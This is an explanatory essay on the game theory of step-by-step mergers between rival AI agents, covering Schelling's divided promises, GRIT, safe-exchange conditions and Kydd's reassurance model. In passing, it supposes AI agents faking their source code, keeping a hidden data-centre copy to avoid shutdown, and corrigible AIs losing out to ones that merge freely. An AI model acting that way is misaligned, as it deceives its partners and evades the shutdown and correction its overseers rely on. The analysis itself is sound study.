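# Step-by-step mergers between rival AI agents and the problem of the last step

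## What would it mean for two AI agents to merge step by step?

In a merger, two AI agents build one successor together, give it a compromise between their goals, and hand it everything they control. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome. People who think about advanced AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly as an answer to what two powerful systems with conflicting goals would do about each other. They could fight, trade or settle into an armed peace, or they could merge, which would end the conflict between them by leaving only one agent.

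Two agents that cannot force each other to keep a bargain can try to merge step by step. Each hands over a small part of its resources, checks that the other has done the same, and then hands over the next part. The problem is that the sequence has a last step, and both sides know it. Whether the merger can still work is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

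*Values handshakes*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length a story by the blogger Scott Alexander that shows why merging might appeal to such agents. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and they meet. War could wipe either of them out. It would also use up resources that they would rather turn into paperclips or thumbtacks, and even the winner might be badly weakened.

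### From trade to merger

The economic case goes back to *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list by the computer engineer Wei Dai, which starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on what economists call agency costs, because the people who run the merged firm have their own aims and somebody has to keep watching them.

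Two AIs, Dai thought, face the same choice on better terms. They can create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it), and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. This joint successor has no private aims, so nobody has to supervise it for ever. The originals need to check only once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed function. In symbols, if U_A and U_B are the utility functions of agents A and B, the joint successor maximises

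U_J = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Dai's more careful version also combines the two AIs' prior probabilities, that is, what each believed before it saw any evidence.

The formula doesn't fix w, so the two sides have to bargain over it, as a commenter remarked under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post from June 2017. A side that can do more harm can expect a larger share. In that discussion's example, a paperclip-making AI has a button that could destroy half of what its rival values, so the merged AI would lean further towards paperclips. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate the harm they can do, and another commenter noted that a weaker AI could fake the size of its army.

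Dai expected that checking a new AI would be much easier than checking what code an existing one runs. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger allowed that two AIs with compatible goals could merge. But they warned that each may suspect the other of lying about its goals, that an AI can fake the source code it shows, and that both will arm if they cannot prove their good faith. Building a successor jointly partly addresses that worry, because A does not need to know what B truly wants as long as the system that ends up with the resources wants what the two of them agreed on.

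But the check does not cover the transfer of assets. A and B may both be certain that the successor will treat them fairly, and B may still prefer to keep its own assets while A hands over its share. Dai did not address this problem for AIs that merge, and he concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily join into a singleton, a single agent without rivals. He raised a similar problem for minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share one utility function. Those minds need a way to verify and enforce the agreement, perhaps a trusted third party, and Dai asked who would fill that role once only two groups remained. The same question applies to two AIs partway through a merger.

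Eleven years later, Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), which argued that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, with merging as the main example. He added that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves. This was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had proposed that people should care mainly whether future robots obey the law, because robots that keep the peace among themselves by the same law would respect human property too. Dai also saw a problem for AI safety, because a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, would have difficulty merging with an AI that is not corrigible, and so might lose out to AIs that are free to combine.

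### Doubts about merging

A step-by-step merger assumes that each AI has a utility function that could be averaged with the other's. Present systems are large neural networks, and whatever goals they have are encoded somewhere in their learned parameters. The December 2020 post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that merging suits transparent agents whose goals can be stated compactly and formally, and that systems that grow out of current methods may remain as opaque to one another as people are. They could even be worse than people at showing good faith, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life, while two separately trained AIs may have no similar background in common.

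A defender of merging can reply that the AIs need no formula. It might be enough to isolate the parts of each network that do the valuing, or to train the successor afresh towards a target that both sides accept. Perhaps so, but then Dai's one-time check becomes the hard part, since A and B would have to establish what a trained network really wants. (Engineers do already "merge" AI models by averaging their weights. That technique combines the skills of two networks and involves no bargain and no transfer of property.)

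The ability to coordinate also comes in degrees, and AIs may acquire it slowly. On this view, it is a mistake to predict what the first powerful AIs will do by reasoning from perfect mergers, because those AIs may be only modestly better than humans at ensuring that deals are kept. *Commitment and credibility* describes a similar path, in which early systems are superhuman in other ways but poor at binding themselves, and later systems have rebuilt themselves to be transparent because transparency benefits them. The early period is the relevant one for step-by-step mergers, since agents that could bind themselves completely would have no use for small steps.

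Opinion has not settled since. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, sorted AI futures into "AI monotheism", where one self-improving system becomes vastly more intelligent than everything else, and "AI polytheism", and asked how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs. In the discussion under *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a critic doubted that competition would favour friendship, play or democracy, largely because AIs can merge and copy themselves, so an AI that gets more chips runs more copies of itself. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* is cautious about whether advanced AI will make binding deals possible, and holds that such deals would need much more powerful mechanisms than now exist. These are all forecasts, and no merger of this kind has yet taken place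 to test them.

### The four-step plan

The fullest proposal for a gradual merger is only a few lines long. It comes from the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, in the middle of an argument about whether rational AIs would ever go to war. One side held that war wastes resources, so that sufficiently rational agents would agree on its likely outcome and divide things in that proportion without fighting. Against this a commenter cited the political scientist James Fearon, who found two main reasons why rationally led states fight anyway: they hold private information, and they cannot commit themselves to a peaceful bargain. Another objection was that an AI able to prove its own rationality would also be able to fake the proof. The plan is an attempt to do without any such proof:

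1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, by any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

The idea's proposer claimed that the process can be designed so that any deviation helps the opposing side. An objector immediately replied that either side can defect on the last step by withholding its own part while the other delivers. If both original agents are supposed to shut down at the same moment, each does better by staying on while the other shuts down. The objector added, from experience in business, that almost every deal includes some cheating and that the cheating is new every time. The proposer replied only that an AI could devise a very secure merging process and that humans don't have to write it themselves.

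That answer may be true, but it is thin. It names no process, and the objection was about a particular item on the list, shutdown. During the gradual transfer before shutdown, B can stop delivering if it notices that A has stopped. Shutdown is worse because B can do nothing afterwards. It is the extreme case of an irreversible step, which is a handover that nobody can take back.

At the point of shutdown, an original can defect only if the transfer was incomplete, since otherwise all the compute belongs to the joint successor and the original has no machine to run on. But completeness is hard to verify, and a hidden data centre with a copy of A on it would be enough for A to defect. *Commitment and credibility* makes a related point about AIs that open themselves to inspection, which is that a search of the agent's internal structure would not show whether it had earlier changed something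 in its surroundings. The shutdown objection is therefore an objection to the last transfer, whatever form it takes, because a side can still withhold something of value when the other has no later step at which to respond. Whether this also undermines the earlier steps depends on how both sides reason about the last one.

### What the agents cannot rely on

This analysis assumes that nothing enforces the deal, whether a court, a guarantor or binding code. Any one of these would solve most of the problem.

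People ordinarily solve this problem with courts. A commenter in the 2017 discussion observed that enforced property rights work as a commitment device, because each party knows beforehand that the other cannot simply take the goods. The most powerful agents in the world may have no such authority above them. *Commitment and credibility* considers a replacement, an arbiter that several AIs build together and make far more capable than any of them, so that it can judge whether their promises are sincere. The arbiter might take a lot of resources to run, and because it would itself be a joint project, each party could fail to contribute to it.

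Binding code is the more exotic possibility. Researchers on *program equilibrium* study games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before it moves. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation, because a player who submits anything else loses the other's cooperation. Daniel Filan, in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, recalled a tournament in which many entrants used a cruder method. They searched the opponent's code for a string of text that signalled cooperation, and defected if they did not find it. Both methods depend on each side knowing that the code it reads is the code that will run. Two rival AIs, each running on hardware the other cannot inspect, may have no way to know this.

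### A single handover as a game

Suppose A and B each hold 100 units of computing power. A unit that its owner keeps is worth 1 to the owner and nothing to the other side. A unit held by the joint successor is worth 0.75 to each side.

Each side gets 0.75 from a unit the successor holds because some work serves both goals at once, such as basic research, energy supply, or the defence that each side no longer needs against the other. If half of every unit goes into shared work, each side gets the full 0.5 from that half, plus 0.25 from an equal split of the rest. Without shared work, each side would get only 0.5. A unit is therefore worth 1 in total when its owner keeps it and 1.5 when the successor has it.

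Now suppose the merger consists of one handover, in which both sides decide at the same moment whether to deliver all 100 of their units. If both deliver, the successor holds 200 units and each side gets 200 × 0.75 = 150. If neither does, each keeps its 100. If A withholds while B delivers, A keeps its own 100 and gets 0.75 from each of B's units, for a total of 175, while B gets 75. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

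| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 150, 150 | 75, 175 |
| **A withholds** | 175, 75 | 100, 100 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If B delivers, A gets 175 by withholding and 150 by delivering. If B withholds, A gets 100 by withholding and 75 by delivering. Either way, A gains 25 by keeping its compute, and the same holds for B. So both withhold, and each ends with 100 instead of the 150 it would have if both delivered. The gain of 25 is called the temptation, which is what a side gains at a given step by defecting instead of delivering, not counting any later consequences.

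The exact figures do not matter much. If r is the value to each side of a unit held by the successor, a merger is worthwhile when 200r exceeds 100, or r is above 0.5. Each side gains by withholding units when r is below 1, because a unit is then worth more to it kept than handed over. Any r between 0.5 and 1 therefore gives a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 1 or more, neither side gains by cheating. Designs that aim to remove the incentive to betray try to reach this range in various ways.

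Talking does not help here. One commenter in the 2017 discussion thought that a prisoner's dilemma stops being one once the prisoners can communicate, and was told that they need a commitment each can verify. As the table shows, A still gets 175 by breaking any promise it makes, and B knows this.

The position changes if betrayal carries a cost. Suppose that a side which withholds while its partner delivers loses 35, say because it minds breaking an agreement. The lone defector's payoff falls from 175 to 140, and the rest stays as it was:

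| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 150, 150 | 75, 140 |
| **A withholds** | 140, 75 | 100, 100 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, or assurance game, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does not. Mutual delivery is now stable, since an agent that withheld would get 140 instead of 150. Mutual withholding is also stable, and fear alone can keep two well-disposed agents there. If p is the probability that B delivers, A expects 150p + 75(1 − p) from delivering and 140p + 100(1 − p) from withholding, so delivering is better only when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. B's promise to deliver is still no proof that it will, because B gains 40 from A's delivery even if it plans to withhold, and so would make the promise either way.

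So far the two sides have moved at the same time. Now they take turns, with the payoffs from the first table. A decides first, and B sees A's choice before deciding. The standard way to analyze such a game is *backward induction*, which means finding the best move at the last decision, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first. B decides last. If A has delivered, B gets 175 by withholding and 150 by delivering. If A has withheld, B gets 100 by withholding and 75 by delivering. B therefore withholds either way. A anticipates this, so it expects 75 from delivering and 100 from withholding, and it withholds too. Moving first gains A nothing, and B receives none of A's compute.

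Backward induction also separates believable plans from unbelievable ones. Suppose B now moves first and A has a button that destroys half of everything both sides hold. A threatens to press it unless B delivers. If B believes the threat, it expects to end up with 75 if it delivers, because A then keeps its own compute, and 50 if it refuses, because A presses the button. So B delivers. Neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, which makes the pair of plans a *Nash equilibrium*, the basic notion of a stable outcome in game theory. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that A would not carry out. If B refused, A would have 50 if it pressed the button and 100 if it didn't.

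A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs. It is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point in the game, including points the players never reach. In the only such equilibrium here, B refuses, A does not press, and both keep 100. Promises have to pass the same test as threats. If B promises to hand over its 100 units once A has delivered, the promise is credible only if B would still want to keep it then, and under the first table B would not. Splitting the 100 units into smaller handovers does not change the values of 1 and 0.75, but it changes how much A can lose before it finds out whether B will keep its promise.

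## Why would many small concessions be safer than one large one?

In a single handover, A stakes all 100 units on what B does at one moment, and then has nothing left to withhold. If the two sides divide the handover into parts, each keeps something the other wants until the end. The classic statement of this idea is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

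### Schelling's divided promise

Schelling argued that a bargain needs a promise whenever one side's final action is outside the other's control, and that convincing promises are hard to make. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges. This right is useful to the company because it would struggle to borrow money if nobody could sue it. A kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner has the same difficulty. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither of them can make the promise binding.

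When no court can enforce a deal, a trader may still keep his word if cheating would lose him future business worth more than the immediate gain. Schelling added that two parties with no future dealings can create the same incentive by dividing their one deal into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does. Whoever sends second is tempted to keep the money, the other expects this, and so neither sends anything. If each sends the million in many small gifts instead, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither ever risks more than one gift. The merger has the same structure, with the joint successor in place of the Red Cross.

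Schelling also recommended that two sides facing a large issue first practice by settling some minor ones, so that each sees that the other understands the long-run value of good faith. He warned adversaries against running out of minor issues. If East and West had nothing left to discuss except the final disposition of all territories and armaments, he thought, they might be unable even to open talks.

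Economists have seen the same method in diplomacy. A research project on deals without enforcement, which the National Science Foundation funded in 1989, gave the Camp David peace treaty between Israel and Egypt as an example. According to the project's summary, the two countries arranged to carry out the treaty in alternating steps because they knew enforcement would be a problem.

### Starting without an agreement

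Schelling's two donors have already agreed on what each will give, but hostile powers may not get that far. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one of them to begin alone. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side makes a series of small concessions without any prior deal. According to Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, it announces each one in advance and makes larger ones if the rival reciprocates. If the response is weak, it keeps the risks low. The concessions should also differ in kind. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* emphasises that each should be small and reversible enough to leave the country's security intact.

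GRIT resembles *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying whatever the other side did last. But once two tit-for-tat players are both defecting, they keep defecting. Osgood's initiator can end this because it makes its first few concessions without requiring anything in return. It also explains publicly what it is doing and makes larger concessions as the rival responds, whereas tit-for-tat involves no announcements and has no rule about the size of the next move.

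An opening of this kind can risk little. In the example of A and B, A loses 0.25 on each unit it hands over if B gives nothing in return, because a unit held by the successor is still worth 0.75 to A. A would lose a total of 1 on four such gifts. It would gain 50 from a completed merger, so the gifts are worth making even if the chance that they lead to a merger is only about 2 per cent.

President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center, and on 10 June 1963 he took a step much like those it describes. He announced in a speech at American University that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014), *Izvestia* and *Pravda* printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America's recording of it, and the Soviet premier,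 Nikita Khrushchev, matched the initiative. We cannot tell from this one episode how much the method contributed, because both governments already wanted to avoid nuclear war and limit the cost of the arms race.

Kennedy's concession also differs from a step in a merger because it was reversible. He could have ordered new tests if Moscow had exploited the pause, but A cannot recover compute that the joint successor already controls.

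Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. This protects each player from having the other's concessions taken back, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating, which is to return to defection. A victim can only withhold the further increases it would otherwise have made. If both players went straight to full cooperation, there would be no increases left to withhold, and each would do better to cheat at that moment. Cooperation therefore has to rise gradually, and in their model, which has no last period, it keeps rising without ever reaching its limit. Lockwood and Thomas credit Schelling as perhaps the first to see that irreversibility leads to gradualism. One of their examples is disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

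### A condition for safe exchange

Agreements between software agents that trade for their owners are particularly hard to enforce. An agent can vanish by ending its own process, and the other party may not know whom it represented or which country's law applies. Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, proposed splitting the exchange into chunks so that it would not need enforcement. Sandholm (1997), in *Unenforced E-commerce transactions*, recommended the method for parties who cannot identify each other or have no practical way to sue.

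Their condition is that, at every point, each side must gain more from the rest of the exchange than from leaving with what it already has. Suppose a seller owes goods and a buyer owes money. Let C be what the undelivered goods will cost the seller, V what they are worth to the buyer, and P the money that the buyer has not yet paid. The seller has a reason to continue if P is at least C, and the buyer has one if V is at least P. Both therefore continue as long as

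C ≤ P ≤ V

In an example sale of ten data files, each file costs the seller 1 to supply, is worth 3 to the buyer and has a price of 2, so at the start C is 10, P is 20 and V is 30. The seller can safely send three files before it receives any money, because the remaining seven are worth 21 to a buyer who owes 20. If it sent a fourth, the remaining six would be worth only 18, and the buyer would do better to leave without paying. The condition therefore sets the largest safe delivery and the largest safe payment at each point, and Sandholm and Lesser solved for both in general.

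They also gave a fast algorithm that finds a safe sequence of deliveries, if one exists, when the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. When the parts do depend on each other, they found that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The parts of a powerful AI's holdings would probably depend on each other. Processors, for example, are of little use without the power station that supplies them, so A and B would have to agree on the order of delivery as well as the amount.

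The condition fails at the last chunk. If the buyer pays for the last file first, P falls to 0 while C is still 1, and the seller leaves. If the seller sends the last file first, V falls to 0 while P is still 2, and the buyer leaves. The last chunk is safe only if leaving brings a separate penalty, such as a damaged reputation. Splitting the trade into chunks reduces how large this penalty must be. A seller paid in full in advance would deliver all ten files only if its reputation were worth at least 10 to it, while a seller with one file left needs a reputation worth only 1. Sandholm later designed a planning program for online trade in which each party states how much gain it would give up to avoid such a penalty. The program then searches for a safe sequence with as few chunks as possible.

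Sandholm and Wang's *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* compares several other protections, including reputation and third parties that step in only if an exchange fails. It finds that whether safe exchange is possible depends partly on the costs of defection, transfer and escrow (paying somebody to hold the goods until both sides have delivered). Reputation and escrow both need outsiders, which the last two powerful AIs would not have.

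### Ten steps of 10 units

Suppose A and B hand over their compute in ten steps of 10 units each. At every step, both deliver at the same moment and then check what arrived. If either side withholds its part, the other delivers nothing more. This threat is credible because a side that expects nothing further in return is better off keeping its units.

When both sides deliver at a step, the successor receives 20 units, which are worth 15 to each side. Each side would have had 10 by keeping its own units, so each gains 5. A side that withholds while the other delivers keeps its 10 and gets 7.5 from the other's units. Its total is 17.5, so the temptation to withhold is the 2.5 it gains over delivering. The victim gives up units worth 10 and gets 7.5 from them, so it loses 2.5, compared with 25 in the single handover.

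The table shows what happens if one side defects at a given step and the transfer ends there. A completed merger would give each side 150.

| Step | Temptation | Gains still to come after this step | Defector's final total | Victim's final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 45 | 107.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 40 | 112.5 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 35 | 117.5 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 30 | 122.5 | 112.5 |
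| 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 127.5 | 117.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 20 | 132.5 | 122.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 15 | 137.5 | 127.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 10 | 142.5 | 132.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 5 | 147.5 | 137.5 |

At each of these nine steps, a defector gains 2.5 and gives up at least 5. The victim is also fairly well protected. It ends up with less than the 100 it started with only if it is betrayed at step 1, because one completed step gains it twice as much as a betrayal takes away. No steps follow step 10, so nothing offsets the temptation to defect there. The gains in the third column also count only if both sides expect the later steps to go ahead.

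This argument needs only two steps. With two steps of 50 units, the temptation at the first is 12.5 and the gain still to come is 25, so delivering is the better choice. Adding steps reduces what a victim can lose and makes the last, unprotected step smaller. The extra steps matter more when the merger creates less value. Suppose a unit held by the successor is worth only 0.55 to each side. In a ten-step transfer, the temptation at each step is then 4.5 and a completed step brings a gain of only 1. The gains still to come outweigh the temptation through step 5 but not from step 6 onwards, so half of each side's compute is unprotected. With a hundred steps of one unit each, only the last five units are unprotected.

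Small steps let a dishonest partner cheat a little at a time. Schelling noticed that someone who faces a large, all-or-nothing penalty may be able to break the rules in pieces too small to trigger it. B might deliver 9 units where it owes 10, and A would be unlikely to abandon the merger over one unit. Schelling's remedy for such problems was to divide the penalty too, as when a donor country responds to each small misuse of aid with a small cut. Likewise, A can hold back one unit at the next step. B gained 0.25 by keeping its unit but loses the 0.75 that A's unit would have brought it. A gains 0.25 by holding back, so B has little reason to doubt that A will do so.

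The limit on losses holds only if the joint successor puts each unit to use as it arrives. A builder who has finished three quarters of a house can demand more money, because the unfinished house is of little use to the owner and a new builder would have to find out what remains to be done. Similarly, if the successor were useless until it had received everything, a victim at step 6 would lose all 60 units it had delivered, and B could demand a larger weight for its own goals in return for continuing. Sandholm and Lesser thought that exchange in chunks would hinder unfair renegotiation, but here it would do so only if A could walk away at each step without a large loss.

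The payoffs also leave out the possibility of a fight. After a betrayal in the single handover, the defector has 100 units and the victim has none. A betrayal at step 1 of ten is much less dangerous for the victim, which still has 90 units to the defector's 100. At step 9 the defector's lead is still 10 units, but it has twice as much as the victim, 20 units to 10. Whether that advantage matters depends on whether the successor, which holds 170 units at that point, can defend itself and the victim.

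### Incentives and evidence

None of these calculations depends on B's character. Even if A knew for certain that B was entirely selfish, delivering at step 3 would still be B's best move as long as B expected the rest of the merger to follow. A would learn nothing new from the delivery, but it would not need to, because the schedule itself limits the losses and leaves further gains to come.

A separate argument for small steps is that they help each side find out what its rival is like. Schelling pointed out both that neither donor ever risks more than one gift and that each can test the other's good faith without risking much. But he wanted the practice deals to show mainly prudence, meaning that each side understands why keeping faith is in its own interest. A prudent B delivers at steps 1 to 9 because it can do the arithmetic in the table, and the same arithmetic gives it a reason to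 withhold at step 10.

The two arguments can work against each other. The stronger B's incentive to deliver at a given step, the less A can learn from a delivery, because a selfish B and a well-meaning B would both make it. A would see the same nine deliveries in a row from either. A concession is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile rival would have refused to make it. Some political scientists have interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War in this way.

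## Can a costly concession show that a rival is trustworthy?

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how two rivals that distrust each other might find out whether the distrust is justified. He applied the model to Gorbachev and developed it further in chapter 7 of his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The concessions in this *reassurance game* are *costly signals*, which are actions that reveal an agent's type because an agent of the other type would not find them worth taking.

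Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition is often plausible for states but may not be for two AIs that are about to merge, as the example of A and B will show.

### Two rounds and two types

Each of the two players is either trustworthy, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or untrustworthy, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each knows its own type but not the other's. *Trust*, written t, is the probability a player assigns to its rival being trustworthy. For simplicity, both players start with the same t.

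Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the game with simple numbers. (A security dilemma arises when the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, so that even peaceful states can end up in an arms race.) One round brings a player the following:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
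| **Trustworthy player defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Untrustworthy player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Untrustworthy player defects** | 2 | 0 |

Both types lose 1 if they cooperate and the rival defects. They differ only in what they want to do when the rival cooperates.

The players do this twice. In each round they choose at the same time, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The first round's payoffs are α times as large as the second round's, so if α is 0.5, the first round counts for half as much.

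In the second round, an untrustworthy player always defects. A trustworthy player cooperates only if it thinks the probability p that its rival will cooperate is at least 1/2. Its expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) from cooperating and p from defecting, and the two are equal when p is 1/2. So a first-round concession helps a trustworthy pair if it raises each side's confidence that the other will cooperate above 1/2.

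If trust is high enough (t is at least 1/2) and the stakes are low, both types cooperate in the first round, and only the trustworthy ones cooperate in the second. Game theorists call this a *pooling* equilibrium because both types behave alike in the first round, so nobody learns anything from it. A trustworthy player cooperates again because it trusted its rival enough from the start, while an untrustworthy player cooperates at first so that it can exploit this trust when more is at stake.

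If the stakes are low and t is below 1/2, untrustworthy players can imitate trustworthy ones only some of the time. If they all cooperated in the first round, trust would stay below 1/2, nobody would cooperate in the second round, and the imitators would gain nothing. If none of them did, a concession would prove that a player was trustworthy, so an untrustworthy player would gain by faking one. In the resulting *mixed* equilibrium, untrustworthy players make the concession with some probability, and trustworthy players who receive one cooperate in the second round only some of the time. Trust reaches 1/2 after a concession only if untrustworthy players concede with a probability of at most t/(1 − t), which is 1/2 when t is 1/3.

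When trust is low and the first-round stakes are high, both types defect in both rounds. A trustworthy player would like to cooperate, but it would lose too much if its rival were untrustworthy. In the *separating* equilibrium, which lies between these extremes, only trustworthy players cooperate in the first round. After that, two trustworthy players know each other's type and cooperate fully.

Defection by everybody in both rounds is also an equilibrium, at every level of trust and every size of stakes. As in the single stag hunt, mutual fear is enough to keep trustworthy players there. Kydd sets this outcome aside because he finds it unrealistic that players with enough trust would settle on defection when both could do better. Two AIs that can talk before the first step would probably find it even easier to settle on the better outcome. Even so, trustworthy rivals might fail to achieve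 what his results show is possible.

### The stakes at which the types separate

Two comparisons determine the limits of the separating equilibrium. Suppose everyone expects trustworthy players to cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones to defect. A player that defects in the first round reveals itself as untrustworthy and gets 0 in the second.

Take an untrustworthy player first. If it defects, it gains 2α from a trustworthy rival and nothing from an untrustworthy one, so it expects 2αt. If it cooperates, it gets α from a trustworthy rival and then another 2 by betraying that rival in the second round, but it loses α if its rival is untrustworthy. Defecting is at least as good when

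2αt ≥ t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α

which simplifies to α ≥ 2t.

A trustworthy player that cooperates gets 2α and then 2 if its rival is trustworthy, and loses α if it isn't. If it defects, it gets α from a trustworthy rival in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α ≥ αt

which simplifies to α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. When t is 1/2 or more, this always holds. When t is below 1/2, it holds as long as α is no larger than 2t/(1 − 2t). The types therefore separate when

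2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

with no upper limit if t is 1/2 or more. The whole game then looks like this:

| First-round stakes | Trust below 1/2 | Trust of 1/2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| α below 2t | Untrustworthy players sometimes imitate (mixed) | Everyone cooperates first (pooling) |
| α from 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t) | Only trustworthy players cooperate first (separating) | Only trustworthy players cooperate first, for any α from 2t up |
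| α above 2t/(1 − 2t) | Everyone defects in both rounds | Does not arise |

When t is 1/3, the separating range for α is 2/3 to 2, which agrees with Yoder and Haynes's predictions for their experiment. At that level of trust, they expect imitation when α is 0.6 or less, separation at 0.8 and 1, and no cooperation at 2, where a trustworthy player is indifferent.

The range is never empty as long as t is above zero. When t is below 1/2, dividing 2t by 1 − 2t gives a number larger than 2t, because 1 − 2t is less than 1. This is the basis for Kydd's claim that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they start with smaller stakes.

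But the range gets very narrow as trust falls. At a trust of 0.1, it runs from 0.2 to 0.25. At 0.01, it runs from 0.02 to about 0.0204, so the largest suitable concession is only 2 per cent bigger than the smallest.

### How large the first handover must be

A two-step merger has the same structure, where α is the size of the first handover divided by the size of the second. If the payoffs were those of Yoder and Haynes, a side would have to hand over a share between 2t/(1 + 2t) and 2t of everything it owns in the first step.

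| Trust | Separating range of α | First handover, out of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 to 2 | 40 to 66.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.67 | 28.6 to 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 16.7 to 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.11 | 9.1 to 10 |

Suppose that A and B start by handing over 10 units each and then hand over the other 90 at once. The first step separates trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones only if trust is between 5 and about 5.6 per cent. Nobody delivers if trust is lower, and if it is higher, an untrustworthy B has a reason to deliver its 10 units, at least some of the time, and wait for A's 90. If A's trust is 1/3, it has to risk at least 40 units to find out whether B is trustworthy, far more than it would risk in the small steps that limit losses.

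A also can't learn much from B's opinion about the schedule. An untrustworthy B would prefer a small first step followed by a large one, but saying so might reveal that it is untrustworthy, and it can agree to a larger first step and lose nothing until that step arrives.

Those figures still flatter the merger, because A and B have different payoffs from the players of Yoder and Haynes. Compared with both sides keeping their compute, a unit that both deliver brings each side a net gain of 0.5. A side that delivers a unit alone loses 0.25, and a side that withholds one while the other delivers gains 0.75. These are the payoffs of an untrustworthy agent. Let a trustworthy agent also mind betraying its partner, at the earlier stag hunt's rate of 0.35 a unit. It then gains only 0.4 by cheating, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by cooperating. The same two comparisons now give

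3t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 1.4t)

When t is 1/3, this range runs from 1 to 1.25, so the first handover must be between 50 and about 55.6 units. When t is 0.1, the range is empty, because a trustworthy agent would risk at most about 19 units and an untrustworthy one would imitate it up to about 23. No first handover can distinguish the two agents until trust reaches about 24 per cent.

The reason is that an untrustworthy agent gains more than a trustworthy one from reaching the second step of the merger. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, both types gain 2 in the second round, the trustworthy player by completing it and the untrustworthy player by betraying its rival. In the merger, completion brings 0.5 a unit and betrayal brings 0.75, so the untrustworthy agent will take larger risks in the first step to reach the second. Kydd's condition therefore fails at low trust. A stronger dislike of betrayal would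 reduce the trust that A and B need, but never to zero, because it does not make completing the merger more valuable.

Whether any two trustworthy rivals can reassure each other therefore depends on the payoffs. They can if trustworthy agents value finishing the merger at least as much as untrustworthy agents value cheating. If cheating on the last handover is worth more, A and B need a fair amount of trust before they begin.

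### The Goldilocks objection

Kydd's model was an answer to offensive realism, the view in international relations that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. Two critics of reassurance, Evan Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato, argue that costly signals face a "Goldilocks problem". In their view, when a state is insecure, a concession big enough to show peaceful intentions is too dangerous even for a peaceful government. When a state is secure enough to make the concession, a hostile government can safely make it too, and will do so to hide its plans until a better opportunity comes, so the concession doesn't show which kind of government made it.

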